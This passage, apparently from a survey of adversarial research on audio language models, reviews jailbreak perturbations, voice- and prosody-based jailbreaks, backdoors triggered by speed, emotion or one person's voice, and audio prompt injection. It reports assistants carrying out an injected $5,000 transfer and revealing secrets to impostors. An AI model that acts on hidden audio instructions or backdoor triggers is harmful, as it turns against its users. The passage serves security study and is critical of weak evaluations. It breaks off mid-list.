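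| Loudness limit | Keeps a listener from noticing | Often absent, since the attacker may be the user |
| Test of success | The transcript matches | A judge finds the complete answer harmful |

In an attack on speech recognition, a low loss means that the attacker's false transcript is likely. In a jailbreak, the loss covers only the opening of the model's answer, so the model can agree and then say nothing useful, or give a harmful answer that starts differently. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJailbreak*, consider their reusable jailbreaks harder than reusable attacks on recognizers because the model has to continue properly from the opening. But jailbreaks are easier in one respect, since any harmful answer will do, while a single wrong word spoils a forced transcript.

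### The first perturbation jailbreaks

The earliest results suggest that the attacker gains more than they lose. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) attacked four models they had built at Amazon to answer spoken questions in text. The models shared an audio encoder and used either Flan-T5 or Mistral as the language model. Neither language model came with safety training, so the researchers added it. Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud, and the attacks used only recordings that a model had first answered safely.

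With full access to the weights, the attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings, compared with less than 8% for random noise. The perturbations were 62 to 68 dB quieter than the speech, or less than a thousandth of its amplitude. On the Mistral models, 80% of the successful attacks took fewer than 20 steps. Carlini and Wagner had needed thousands of steps to force a transcript, though the models and search methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

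The comparison with noise was uneven. Each recording got three tries with noise, while the attack could search for up to 100 steps and stopped at the first answer that an automatic judge, the language model Claude 2.1, rated harmful and relevant. A longer search has more chances to benefit from the judge's mistakes, but extra chances alone cannot explain the whole result. On one Flan-T5 model, faint noise succeeded on 0.3% of recordings in three tries. At that rate, 100 independent tries would succeed on about 10%, while the attack succeeded on 93%.

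The perturbations worked poorly on other models. When Peri and colleagues computed them on one of the four models and applied them to another, at most 19.5% succeeded, although all four had the same encoder. A shared encoder therefore does not guarantee transfer when the search also runs through the language model. On SpeechGPT, which other researchers had built, the transferred perturbations succeeded on 6% to 10% of recordings, while random noise succeeded on 20% to 22%. Perturbations applied to a different question also worked no better than noise.

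The attacks were also fragile. Adding random noise 60 dB quieter than the speech cut the success rate from more than 90% to between 3% and 8%. An attacker who knew about the added noise could still succeed, but less often and with a louder perturbation.

### Models that read codes

*AdvWave* searches for codes first and a matching sound afterwards, so it can attack models such as SpeechGPT that read discrete codes. Because models begin their answers in different ways, it also replaces the fixed opening with one that resembles how the target model answers harmless requests. It places the added sound after the spoken request and shapes it to resemble a car horn or another city noise.

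The test used 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech, and a language model judged the answers. The attack raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 60% on SpeechGPT, from 2% to 88% on Qwen2-Audio and from 52% to 75% on LLaMA-Omni. LLaMA-Omni's safety training was already weak, so most of its 75% would have occurred without the attack. Counting every answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, instead of using the language model's judgment, raises LLaMA-Omni's share on the unmodified requests from 52% to 93%.

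Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked only SpeechGPT. They call their attack white-box, but it uses no gradients. The attacker, who knows the speech tokenizer and can read the loss for a desired answer, tries replacement codes one position at a time and keeps those that lower the loss. A second step then converts the codes into sound. Across 60 questions, the attack succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 23% for the plain spoken questions. The researchers judged success mainly by hand.

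In the same study, a spoken request wrapped in a fictional story, with no computed sound, succeeded 75% of the time, compared with the 89%. Sounds computed from scratch, with no spoken request, drew forbidden answers 83% of the time. A filter that looks for harmful words in the recording would find none in these sounds.

Results for SpeechGPT also depend heavily on the questions asked and how the answers are judged. When the speech was unmodified, 5% of its answers were harmful in AdvWave's test and 23% in Ma and colleagues' test. Peri and colleagues rated 39% unsafe, including some that did not address the question. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for unmodified speech.

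### One sound that silences or redirects a model

All of these attacks compute a new sound for each request. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, looked for one sound that would work before any recording. They adapted the earlier sound that imitates Whisper's end token, so the objective has a single output as its target:

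maximize the average over x of P(first token = end of answer | sound followed by x, instructions)

A sound of 0.64 seconds, the length that had worked on Whisper, never silenced Qwen2-Audio. A 1.6-second sound silenced it for about 96% of recordings, and a 3.2-second sound for practically all. On IBM's Granite-Speech, the 3.2-second sound worked 98.5% of the time when the model always chose the likeliest next token, but only 46% of the time when it compared several candidate answers before choosing one.

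The sound for Qwen2-Audio also worked on other recordings, languages and instructions. The researchers had computed it on English audiobooks with an instruction to transcribe, and it still silenced the model for at least 96% of the recordings in three other English collections. It worked on 74% of German recordings and at least 92% of French, Japanese and Chinese ones. It usually still worked when the written instruction asked for a translation or the speaker's gender.

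In another version, the sound overrides the written instruction. Qwen2-Audio was instructed to translate English speech into French, but when the sound was added before the speech, it transcribed the English instead. Its word error rate was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% it reached when asked for a transcript, so an operator who saw only the output would see a fluent, accurate transcript.

Selective attacks affect only certain speakers or languages. The attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the model output nothing for one group and the normal transcript for the other.

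| To be silenced | To be left alone | Silenced as intended | Silenced by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2% | 14.7% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 0.3% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 0% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 2.6% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 0% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 0% |

The attack exploits the model's ability to detect a speaker's gender. Qwen2-Audio identifies gender correctly about 93% of the time, and when the attack was meant to silence women, the model's output tended to be longer the more strongly it classified a voice as male. A speech recognizer may also respond to such differences, but developers train integrated models to detect them. The attack that silenced women also raised the word error rate for men from 5.9% to 19.4%.

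Ma and colleagues needed the models' weights to compute the sounds, and they delivered them as audio files. The attacks also did not have to overcome a refusal, because developers do not train models to resist falling silent or doing a harmless task other than the one requested. The results show that an attacker can control these models with a reusable sound, but not that such a sound can make them give forbidden answers.

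### When the user is the victim

In most jailbreak studies, the attacker is the user and controls the entire request. AudioJailbreak (a different work from the benchmark *Audio Jailbreak*) also considers what its designers call a weak adversary, who can only play a sound after somebody else has finished speaking and does not know what that person will say. The search therefore averages over sample requests u and simulated rooms r:

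minimize the average over u and r of loss(u followed by r(x + δ), desired opening)

where x is the sound that the attacker starts from. The averaging over requests is essential. Sounds computed for a single request almost never worked on others, whereas those computed for several succeeded at least 73% of the time on Qwen-Audio, an earlier model in the Qwen2-Audio family. (The paper's introduction gives higher minimums, 76% for the weak adversary and 87% for an attacker who controls the request.)

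Chen and colleagues attacked eight open models directly. When the attacker controlled the request and could compute a sound for each one, the attack succeeded on about half to all of the requests, depending on the model. The weak adversary succeeded nearly every time, but its goal was much easier. In the main tests, the victim asked an everyday question, and the attack had to make the model begin its answer with a fixed, rude refusal. By the usual definition, this is denial of service rather than a jailbreak. The researchers say the higher success rates are likely due to the short target and the lack of relevant safety training.

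The two kinds of attack also differ from SpeechGuard in loudness. For sounds computed for one request, the perturbation could be as loud as the file format allows, and the weak adversary had no separate limit. To compensate, the attacker could disguise the sound by starting from music, a sound effect or harmless speech, or by speeding the result up. Thirty listeners recognized 83% of the undisguised clips as harmful. They found no instruction in 90% of the clips that started from music or sound effects, and could not make out the instruction in 65% of the sped-up ones.

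Chen and colleagues then played the undisguised attacks through a smart speaker in a room with an air conditioner and traffic noise, and recorded them with a phone. The attack worked on all eight models when the search simulated echoes, but without that simulation the weak adversary never succeeded on Qwen-Audio, however loud the perturbation. The table gives the results with echo simulation for a loudspeaker on the opposite side of the phone from the user's voice. The ranges run from the most resistant model to the least resistant.

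| Distance | Share of tries that succeeded | Requests with at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 m | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 m | 22–44% | 30–70% |

These distances are more realistic than the 10 to 20 cm in Liu, Innuganti and Yan's indoor tests on recognizers. But a victim normally asks a question once, so the middle column better indicates the danger. On Qwen-Audio at 1 m, moving the loudspeaker to the same side as the voice lowered the rate over ten tries from 100% to 70%. These tests left out the disguises, so they don't show that an attack can be both disguised and effective in a room.

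The study also tested whether attackers who control the request could use perturbations made on one open model against another. Perturbations from the other models succeeded in at most 1.8% of tries on Qwen2-Audio but in up to 37% on SALMONN and 54% on BLSP. Some of these rates are based on very few requests, because the researchers excluded any that a model answered without an attack. SALMONN's rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which is consistent with three remaining requests tried ten times each. If so, SALMONN had complied with the other 47 of the 50 requests without an attack.

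### Where the perturbation acts

A filter might remove a jailbreak that depended on one range of frequencies. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Qwen2-Audio using AdvWave-P, a variant of AdvWave that spreads a quiet perturbation over the whole recording. The judge counted 0.8% of 520 harmful requests as successful without the perturbation and 76.7% with it.

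The researchers divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time, leaving the speech itself intact. Removing the highest band reduced the attack's success rate to 5.4%. The bands' effects on the success rate ranked in almost exactly the same order as their shares of the perturbation's energy, so this drop does not show that the attack depends on high frequencies in particular. When the researchers redrew the bands so that each held the same energy, removing any one of them reduced the success rate to between 7% and 16%.

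The attack therefore seems to need most of its parts, but losing energy alone does not stop it. When the researchers turned down the entire perturbation by as much energy as one band contained, the attack still succeeded 75% to 79% of the time. Turning it down changes the perturbation less than removing a band does, so they also removed the same amount of energy from scattered points in time and frequency. Removing a continuous band weakened the attack more than scattered removal did at lower frequencies, but both nearly stopped it at higher frequencies.

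An attacker who knows which frequencies are available can partly adapt. In a pilot with 20 requests, the researchers recomputed the perturbation inside a restricted range. Attacks confined to one or two of the tested bands succeeded at most 40% of the time, but attacks spread over a random half of the points in time and frequency succeeded 86% of the time on average. In a test with 16 narrower bands, removing the range from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz weakened the attack most, but without a matched control, the researchers could not tell whether that range is special.

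Chen and colleagues compared the model's hidden states under the full perturbation with those when one band was removed. The more a band's removal changed the states that represent the sound, the more likely it was to break the attack, even after they accounted for energy. The coefficient for this association rose from 0.63 where the sound enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30 of 32.

To test whether the later layers cause the jailbreak or are only associated with it, the researchers tried patching, which copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. They took the states from a run with the full perturbation and inserted them, one layer at a time, into a run with part of it missing. This restored the jailbreak in 83% of cases at the language model's input and in none from layer 18 on. But by layer 18, later positions in the sequence already contained information from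 the incomplete sound, and the patch did not correct them. Because of this limitation and the sample of only 12 requests, the experiment does not show which layer is responsible for the effect.

The audit also checked its judge, GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers labeled 120 answers to attacked requests without knowing how they had been produced. GPT-4o-mini had missed 13% of the answers the researcher labeled harmful and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others, which suggests that it undercounted successes and that the true rate was near 87%. A comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, suggests instead that GPT-4o-mini overcounted. On a set of 50 requests, GPT-5.6-sol counted 64% as successes and GPT-4o-mini counted 76%.

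Counting successes during the search can also overstate how well an attack works. The researchers computed perturbations with a lower and a higher loudness limit, and these succeeded 84% and 76% of the time during the search. When they reloaded the model and reran the same attacks, the rates fell to 32% and 40%. They did not find the cause and based their main results on a third limit, which gave stable attacks.

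### Closed commercial models

GPT-4o is the only closed model in these studies, and the evidence that sound perturbations work against it is weaker than it looks from the headline success rates. AdvWave achieved near-perfect success against GPT-4o with a different method, in which a language model rewrote each request up to 30 times and a synthesizer read it aloud. Perturbations computed on SpeechGPT worked poorly against GPT-4o.

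AudioJailbreak's perturbations never made GPT-4o answer a harmful request. With ten tries per question, the weak adversary made it give the rude refusal to between 13% and 34% of everyday questions, depending on the open model used for the search. Those clips contained an audible instruction to give that refusal. Chen and colleagues note that such instructions sometimes work without any perturbation, so the perturbation may have caused only part of the effect.

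Poor transfer does not prove that GPT-4o is safe, because the attackers computed their sounds on small open models that may have little in common with it, and its input and output filters may have stopped some attacks that would have worked on the model alone. Feng and colleagues say later work produced perturbations that transfer better, but their own comparison of ten open models did not include optimized perturbations. A provider could run the missing test by computing perturbations with full access to its own model and then sending them through the public service with the filters on.

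## What the voice carries beyond the words

A speaker can change what an integrated model receives simply by talking differently, without the long search usually needed to compute an adversarial perturbation. An accent hints at where someone grew up, and a shaking voice suggests fear. Emphasis can change what a question is about. For example, "Did Anna book the flight?" is about the person if the speaker stresses "Anna" and about the purchase if they stress "flight". The voice also identifies the speaker.

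A cascade's transcript drops nearly everything the voice carries beyond the words, but in an integrated model this information can influence whether the model answers or refuses. Anyone who can act, or who has an expressive speech synthesizer, can try to exploit this without access to the model's weights.

### Twenty versions of each request

Feng and colleagues included vocal delivery in their comparison of ten open models. They used a synthesizer to read 100 harmful requests in a neutral male voice, and then in 19 other versions with random combinations of accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language. The attack succeeded if at least one of the 20 versions drew a harmful answer. In another attack, the 20 versions were edits of the neutral recording, such as a change of pitch, added noise or an echo. For "narrative framing", a language model rewrote the request as a role-play, and the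 attacker got a single try. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Plain speech, 1 try | Narrative framing, 1 try | Voices and languages, 20 tries | Sound edits, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 5 | 55 | 62 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 12 | 32 | 3 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 37 | 44 | 3 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 52 | 60 | 37 |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
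| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7 | 35 | 59 | 34 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2 | 20 | 53 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 45 | 24 | 1 |
| Voxtral Mini | 6 | 75 | 53 | 24 |
| Voxtral Small | 19 | 86 | 66 | 40 |
| Average | 7.1 | 37.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 |

On average, varying the voice and language looks like the strongest attack, but it had 20 tries, while plain speech had one. If each try had an independent 7.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 44.5% after eight tries and 77% after 20, which is far above the observed 45.8%.

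Real tries are not independent, and the formula can also underestimate the attacker's success. Feng and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next token, so repeating a refused recording should produce the same refusal. Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni gave no harmful answers to plain speech, so the formula predicts no successes for them, however many tries the attacker makes. But changing the version made a difference, and with 20 different versions the attack succeeded on 44% of requests to Fun-Audio-Chat and 24% of requests to Qwen3-Omni.

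The sound edits are a better comparison because they also had 20 tries, and they succeeded 22.3% of the time. The voice may account for the remaining gap of 23.5 points, but language could too, since only 283 of the 2,000 recordings are in English and the rest are translations into nine other languages. Savoldi and colleagues found that unsafe answers were about twice as common in four other languages as in English. A translated request would also reach the language model in a cascade, so any effect of language isn't specific to integrated models. Feng and colleagues list the accents, emotions and languages among the successful versions, but caution that the list does not show which of them caused the success.

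With one try each, narrative framing succeeded five times as often as plain speech. It also took about 12 seconds per request, including preparation, compared with 75 seconds for the 20 voices. But narrative framing works through the words, which a cascade's transcript would also contain.

Other researchers have varied single traits of the voice. According to Feng and colleagues' review, Roh and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often with synthetic non-native accents than with native ones, and Li and colleagues raised attack success rates by changing the speaker's apparent age and gender. Measuring the effect of delivery alone requires keeping the words and the language fixed.

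### Six ways to say the same words

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) varied prosody, which is the pitch, loudness and timing of speech, while keeping the words the same. They used a commercial synthesizer to record 95 harmful English requests in six deliveries each, and played each recording to Qwen2-Audio once. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges rated it harmful.

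| Delivery | Words per minute | Harmful answers, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 150 | 4 |
| Panic | 185 | 38 |
| Anger | 175 | 35 |
| Fast | 235 | 32 |
| Commanding | 140 | 29 |
| Whisper | 120 | 28 |

On this model, typed requests and requests spoken in a neutral voice each succeeded four times out of 95, while a panicked voice raised the number of harmful answers almost tenfold.

Five of the deliveries used the same synthetic voice, but the commanding one used a deeper, male voice, so its result may partly reflect the change of speaker. Each delivery also changes several acoustic properties at once. Panic, for instance, makes speech faster, higher and more variable in pitch. The experiment therefore shows that delivery matters, but not which property is responsible.

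At least one of the six deliveries worked for 44 of the 95 requests. There were 166 successes in total, so those 44 requests succeeded in nearly four deliveries on average. If the deliveries had succeeded independently of one another, about 84 requests would have succeeded at least once. Instead, the deliveries mostly worked on the same requests. The panicked delivery alone worked for 38 of the 44, and the other five added only six.

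Emotional wording had less effect than an emotional voice. Requests with urgent, angry or authoritative phrasing, read in a flat voice, succeeded 11 times. Adding this phrasing to the emotional deliveries raised the total from 44 to 48, a difference that could be due to chance.

GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (about 16%) in at least one of six deliveries, compared with about 2% when each request was spoken neutrally and tried once. In a test with human voices, three people each read 20 requests, and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers 42% of the time when they sounded panicked and 32% when they sounded commanding. Qian and Li give no rate for the same people speaking neutrally, so it is unclear how much the delivery affected these results.

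Qwen2-Audio's hidden states may offer an explanation. Earlier work on text models found a "refusal direction" in their hidden states, along which refusals differ from compliant answers. On a similar measure in Qwen2-Audio, neutral speech scored +0.42, while fast speech scored −0.18, commanding speech −0.24 and panicked speech −0.31. If this measure tracks the tendency to refuse, a panicked voice weakens that tendency even when the words stay the same.

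Qian and Li then searched for the part of the model where this happens. They ranked its attention heads, which are units that pass information between positions in the sequence, by the following score:

score = how well the head separates harmful answers from refusals × how far panic shifts it away from refusal

The highest-ranked head, in layer 14, scored about 0.22 (0.81 × 0.27). Replacing its activity with activity from harmless runs made harmful answers less frequent, while random replacements had almost no effect.

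Qian and Li call this analysis exploratory and do not claim to have found the cause. They report the direction of these changes but not their size. Fast speech moved the model less far from refusal than commanding speech did, yet succeeded slightly more often. Qian and Li searched 28 layers, but Chen, Kim and colleagues reported 32 layers in the same model. Somebody should resolve this discrepancy before building on the result.

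Their other, simpler explanations are that safety training may contain little emotional speech, or that the model may treat a distressed voice as an emergency in which it should help. The attack succeeded most often on requests about self-harm (10 of 15) and least often on hate speech (4 of 14). This pattern fits the emergency explanation, but the groups are small.

### Whether speech is less safe than text

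Studies that compare speech with text reach different conclusions. Savoldi and colleagues found that most open models were most likely to give harmful or controversial answers when requests were spoken. In Qian and Li's experiment, typed and neutral spoken requests did equally well.

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken versions of a jailbreak that hides requests inside nested stories. A synthesizer read the stories in five persuasive styles, including authoritative, urgent and friendly. The ranges below cover three sets of harmful requests.

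| Model | Success rate, typed | Success rate, spoken in the best of five styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 40–44% | 55–67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–86% | 86–89% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77–99% | 70–86% |

Choosing the most successful style after the test favors speech, and that choice alone could explain some of the smaller gains. It also makes the Qwen2.5-Omni result more convincing, since even the best style did worse than text on all three sets. Yu and colleagues attribute the worse results to instability in how the model processes audio.

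Their headline success rate, 98.26% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from another test, in which software refined the attack over 30 rounds. The same kind of attack in an ordinary synthetic voice reached 89.61%, so the persuasive styles added about nine percentage points.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a more balanced comparison by giving models the same harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. Without a jailbreak, all the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% in English text and 92.1% in clean speech. Jailbreaks reduced refusals in both text and speech, but more in text. The researchers suggest that models write longer and more detailed answers to text and fall back on short refusals in speech. Jailbreaks developed for text may also lose some of their effect when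 read aloud.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. VoxSafeBench averages over many voices, while Yu and colleagues pick the most effective style and Qian and Li report each delivery separately. Only five of VoxSafeBench's more than 100 varied English reference voices are fearful, so averaging could hide an effect as large as that of panic on Qwen2-Audio. The studies also test different models. VoxSafeBench covers newer ones, such as Qwen3-Omni, but not Qwen2-Audio. The evidence suggests that ordinary speech is about as safe as text on most of these models, but that an attacker who chooses the delivery can make it less safe on some.

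Passwords, account numbers and similar secrets are an exception in VoxSafeBench, though mainly for Google's models. When users asked a model to repeat, format or save these details, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 24% of cases in text and 78% in clean speech. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 69% in text and 90% in clean speech. The open models disclosed them slightly less often in speech than in text, but still in more than 60% of cases in both.

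### Recognizing a cue without acting on it

The other half of VoxSafeBench consists of requests whose words are harmless and become a problem only because of the sound. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or a person with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. Before each request, the researchers reminded the model that the right answer might depend on who was speaking, how they spoke and what else was audible. They counted an answer as aware if it mentioned the audible cue and either gave a warning or declined.

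An unaware answer can have several causes. The model may not recognize the cue, may recognize it without acting on it, or may not know what to do about it. Wang and colleagues tested recognition with direct questions, such as whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult. They also added the cue in writing and compared the results:

grounding gap = awareness with the cue in writing − awareness with the cue only in the sound

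knowledge gap = awareness of the best text model − awareness with the cue in writing

The table gives the percentages for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest overall score in the benchmark.

| Cue | Recognized when asked | Aware, cue only in the sound | Aware, cue in writing | Best text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| Angry speaker | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 | 88.8 |
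| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 99.5 |

For a child's voice, Gemini 3 Pro has a grounding gap of 45.5 points and a knowledge gap of only 7.5. It usually responded appropriately when told that the speaker was a child, but often didn't when it had only the voice to go on. Qwen3-Omni is a more extreme case, since it recognized a child's voice 90% of the time when asked but took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers. For anger, Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge gap is much larger, at 56.8 points, because it acted on the anger in only 32% of cases even when the anger was spelled out.

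The scoring gives no credit to a cautious answer that never mentions the cue, so an answer scored as unaware is not always dangerous. Synthetic speech does not seem to explain the failures, since rates with human recordings differed by at most 3.2 points on the cues the researchers checked, which did not include a child's voice or slurred speech.

A cascade would do no better on these requests. Its language model would answer a question about a power drill because the transcript does not show that a child asked it. An integrated model that does not adjust its answer to a child's voice therefore loses an advantage over the cascade but adds no new danger.

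The voice does add a danger when it should make no difference to the answer. In the fairness tests, two speakers with different voices described themselves in identical words, and the model had to choose, for example, the one better suited to a job. A cascade would receive the same text for both. Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral on 53% of spoken English questions about competence when the difference between the candidates was stated in words, but on only 4% when just the voices differed. The questions pushed models to choose, and offering a neutral option raised the average share of neutral answers across the models tested from 2.8% to 14.3%, but the gap between stated and audible differences stayed at about 21 points.

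Another test examined whether models could protect a secret by recognizing the speaker's voice. One person told the model a secret, and then either the same person or an impostor asked for it. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and made the right decision 77% of the time in English, but it still told impostors the secret in about 36% of cases. Most of the open models were close to chance. A model's ability to recognize speakers is therefore a poor substitute for a separate check of the caller's identity.

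### Backdoors in the manner of speaking

An attacker who can tamper with training can teach a model to respond to a vocal trait in a particular way. *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter some of the training data but not the training procedure. The attacker changes the sound of some harmful requests, for example by speeding them up, and pairs them with compliant answers, so that the change becomes a trigger for compliance.

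The researchers altered 5% of the safety examples used to train Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. The table gives the average results for the three models on the researchers' own set of harmful requests.

| Trigger | Harmful answers with the trigger | Refusals without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Changed speed | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 99% |
| Background noise | 89% | 99% |
| Accent | 51% | 99% |
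| Changed volume | 5% | 90% |

A trigger works only if the model can detect it, and these models seem to respond little to volume. Emotion worked as a trigger more than 90% of the time, even when the attacker altered only 3% of the examples. The researchers describe the emotion trigger as a signal mixed into the recording, so the result may not apply to a speaker who is simply upset.

Accent was a less effective trigger than its average suggests. On requests from AdvBench, another test set, the models gave harmful answers 53% of the time with the accent, but they also refused only 55% of requests without it. On this test set, the attack had weakened the models' refusals in general, not just for requests with the accent.

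Some of the successes may also not be due to the altered training. Qian and Li got harmful answers from an ordinary Qwen2-Audio for 34% of requests just by speeding up the speech. Lin and colleagues' tables do not show how the models responded to the triggers before the attack. A success rate of 100% is still far above 34%, so the training probably accounts for most of the effect of speed.

Reading the training data as text would reveal part of this attack, because harmful requests with compliant answers look suspicious, but not the trigger, since the words are the same whether the recording is fast or slow. Filtering the sound helps only when the trigger is separate from the speech. A program that removes everything except speech cut the noise trigger's success rate to 1%, but the speed trigger still worked 83% of the time and the emotion trigger 76%. Combining the model's weights with those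 of a clean model weakened most of the triggers, but it also made Qwen2.5-Omni give irrelevant answers.

### One person's voice as the trigger

All of these triggers require someone to alter the sound after the model is in use. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, removed this requirement by using a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker needs some public recordings of that person and the ability to fine-tune the model, which a dishonest supplier or employee could have. Once the model is fine-tuned, the attacker can wait for the person to speak.

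Developers train recognizers to give the same transcript whoever is speaking, so the attack first makes the model pay more attention to the speaker. For recognizers, the researchers continued the normal training with an extra task, identifying the speaker:

loss = transcription loss + λ × speaker-identification loss

where λ sets the weight of the extra task. Integrated models learned to output a label for each speaker instead. In the second stage, the model learned to give the attacker's chosen output for the target and normal transcripts for everyone else.

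The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The attack used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning system, and the test used real recordings from other sessions. The attack was meant to make the model replace whatever she said with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often the phrase appeared for her, for other speakers in the same collection (VoxCeleb2), and for recordings in FLEURS, a separate speech test set.

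| Model | Target | Other speakers, same collection | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium (recognizer) | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet (recognizer) | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (integrated) | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (integrated) | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

The attack was better hidden in the recognizers than in the integrated models. A buyer who tested either version of Qwen2.5-Omni on FLEURS would probably notice it, because the model produced the phrase for about a fifth to a quarter of the recordings. The rate for the smaller version varied widely between training runs. Whisper-medium never produced the phrase on FLEURS, but its word error rate there rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful buyer might also notice.

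A cascade is therefore also vulnerable to this attack. Its transcript does not record the speaker's identity, but the recognizer's encoder still represents it, and a compromised recognizer can act on it before it outputs any text.

Inspecting transcripts can reveal the damage but not the trigger. If a backdoor responds to a particular word, an investigator could look for a word that the bad outputs share. Here the trigger is the target's voice, which the transcript doesn't record, and the target can say anything. The damage can also be hard to spot, because in one version of the attack the model keeps most of the sentence but adds or removes a "not", so the transcript reads like normal speech with the opposite meaning. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare the transcripts with the recordings, speaker by speaker. An integrated model that answers directly may not produce a transcript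 to compare.

Krčo and colleagues also tested the danger to assistants that act on a user's behalf. They trained speech models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcripts, and the request appeared in 96.9% of them. When they passed these transcripts to GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank, the assistants made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. An operator could read this request in the transcript, but it would look as though the customer had made it.

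Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor, which helps a buyer who can retrain the model. Disguising the speaker's voice before it reached the model made the backdoor activate less often, but an attacker who expected the disguise could get around it.

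## Instructions hidden in recordings and background sound

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model processes for an honest user, such as a recording, a call or the sound of a room. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the person talking to the model wants the forbidden answer. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarize a recorded meeting. One participant has hidden a command in their own audio, and the assistant follows it by emailing the manager's calendar to a stranger.

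Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against hidden instructions, because the injected request can be for something harmless in itself that assistants routinely do, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. The attacker's task is otherwise harder than a jailbreaker's, because they control only some of the sound, do not know what the user will ask and must not alarm the user. AudioJailbreak's weak adversary worked without knowing the user's request, but its main aim was to make the model answer with a rude refusal.

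### Whose words count

An assistant that acts on speech has to determine who spoke, whether they were talking to the assistant and whether they are allowed to give that instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that recognizing the words correctly is not enough to determine any of this. Software helps text assistants somewhat by labeling the user's message and a retrieved web page as different things, but a microphone records the owner, a visitor and the television as one unlabeled waveform.

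Integrated models receive the speakers' voices but make poor use of them. In VoxSafeBench, Gemini 3 Pro revealed secrets to about a third of impostors. The models in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) relied on a description of the main speaker to tell that person from bystanders. Without the description, their accuracy fell much more on bystanders' speech than on the main speaker's.

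*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep track of authority when several people share an assistant. In one group of cases, somebody asks for an action that only another speaker may approve. The model should act if that speaker has already agreed, decline if they have refused, and check if they are undecided. Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 79.2% of the English cases correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.0%. The average over 15 model configurations was just under 50%. Some failures may have been harmless, because refusing an approved action also counts as a failure.

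The scenes contained everyday conflicts between speakers and no hidden sounds, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. The strongest models also made mistakes about speakers' roles when given clean transcripts, so a cascade would not avoid the problem. Models often spoke when nobody had addressed them. When the researchers cut a conversation off before anyone addressed the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied in 21.5% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%.

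Older hidden commands, such as ultrasonic ones, exploited the same weakness, since many voice assistants acted on any speech they could transcribe. Those attacks usually had to imitate a complete command while the user was silent. An attacker can now also hide an instruction in a file that the user submits, and the assistant may have access to email, files and payments.

### A recording that redirects the assistant

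Mixing a spoken command into a recording is the simplest form of injection, but the user may hear it. In April 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* presented AudioHijack, which instead alters the recording until the model starts its answer with words the attacker has chosen. If the attacker wants the model to use a tool, these words are the tool call itself or a sentence announcing it. The model then continues from its own words as if the user had asked for the action.

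The attacker has the model's weights but cannot see or change the user's request, so the search averages over many sample requests u:

minimize the average over u of −log P(chosen answer | altered recording, u) + a × audible change + b × missing attention

where a and b are fixed weights. Attention here is the weight that the model gives to each part of its input when it chooses the next token. The researchers had noticed that attacks failed on unfamiliar requests when the request drew attention away from the recording. The last term therefore penalizes any alteration that leaves the recording with too little attention.

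They tested 13 open models. Each attack used a 15-second recording, 100 requests for the search and 100 different ones for the test, some typed and some spoken. The attacker's aims were to make the model

- claim that it could not hear the recording,
- refuse an ordinary request,
- state a falsehood,
- show a phishing link,
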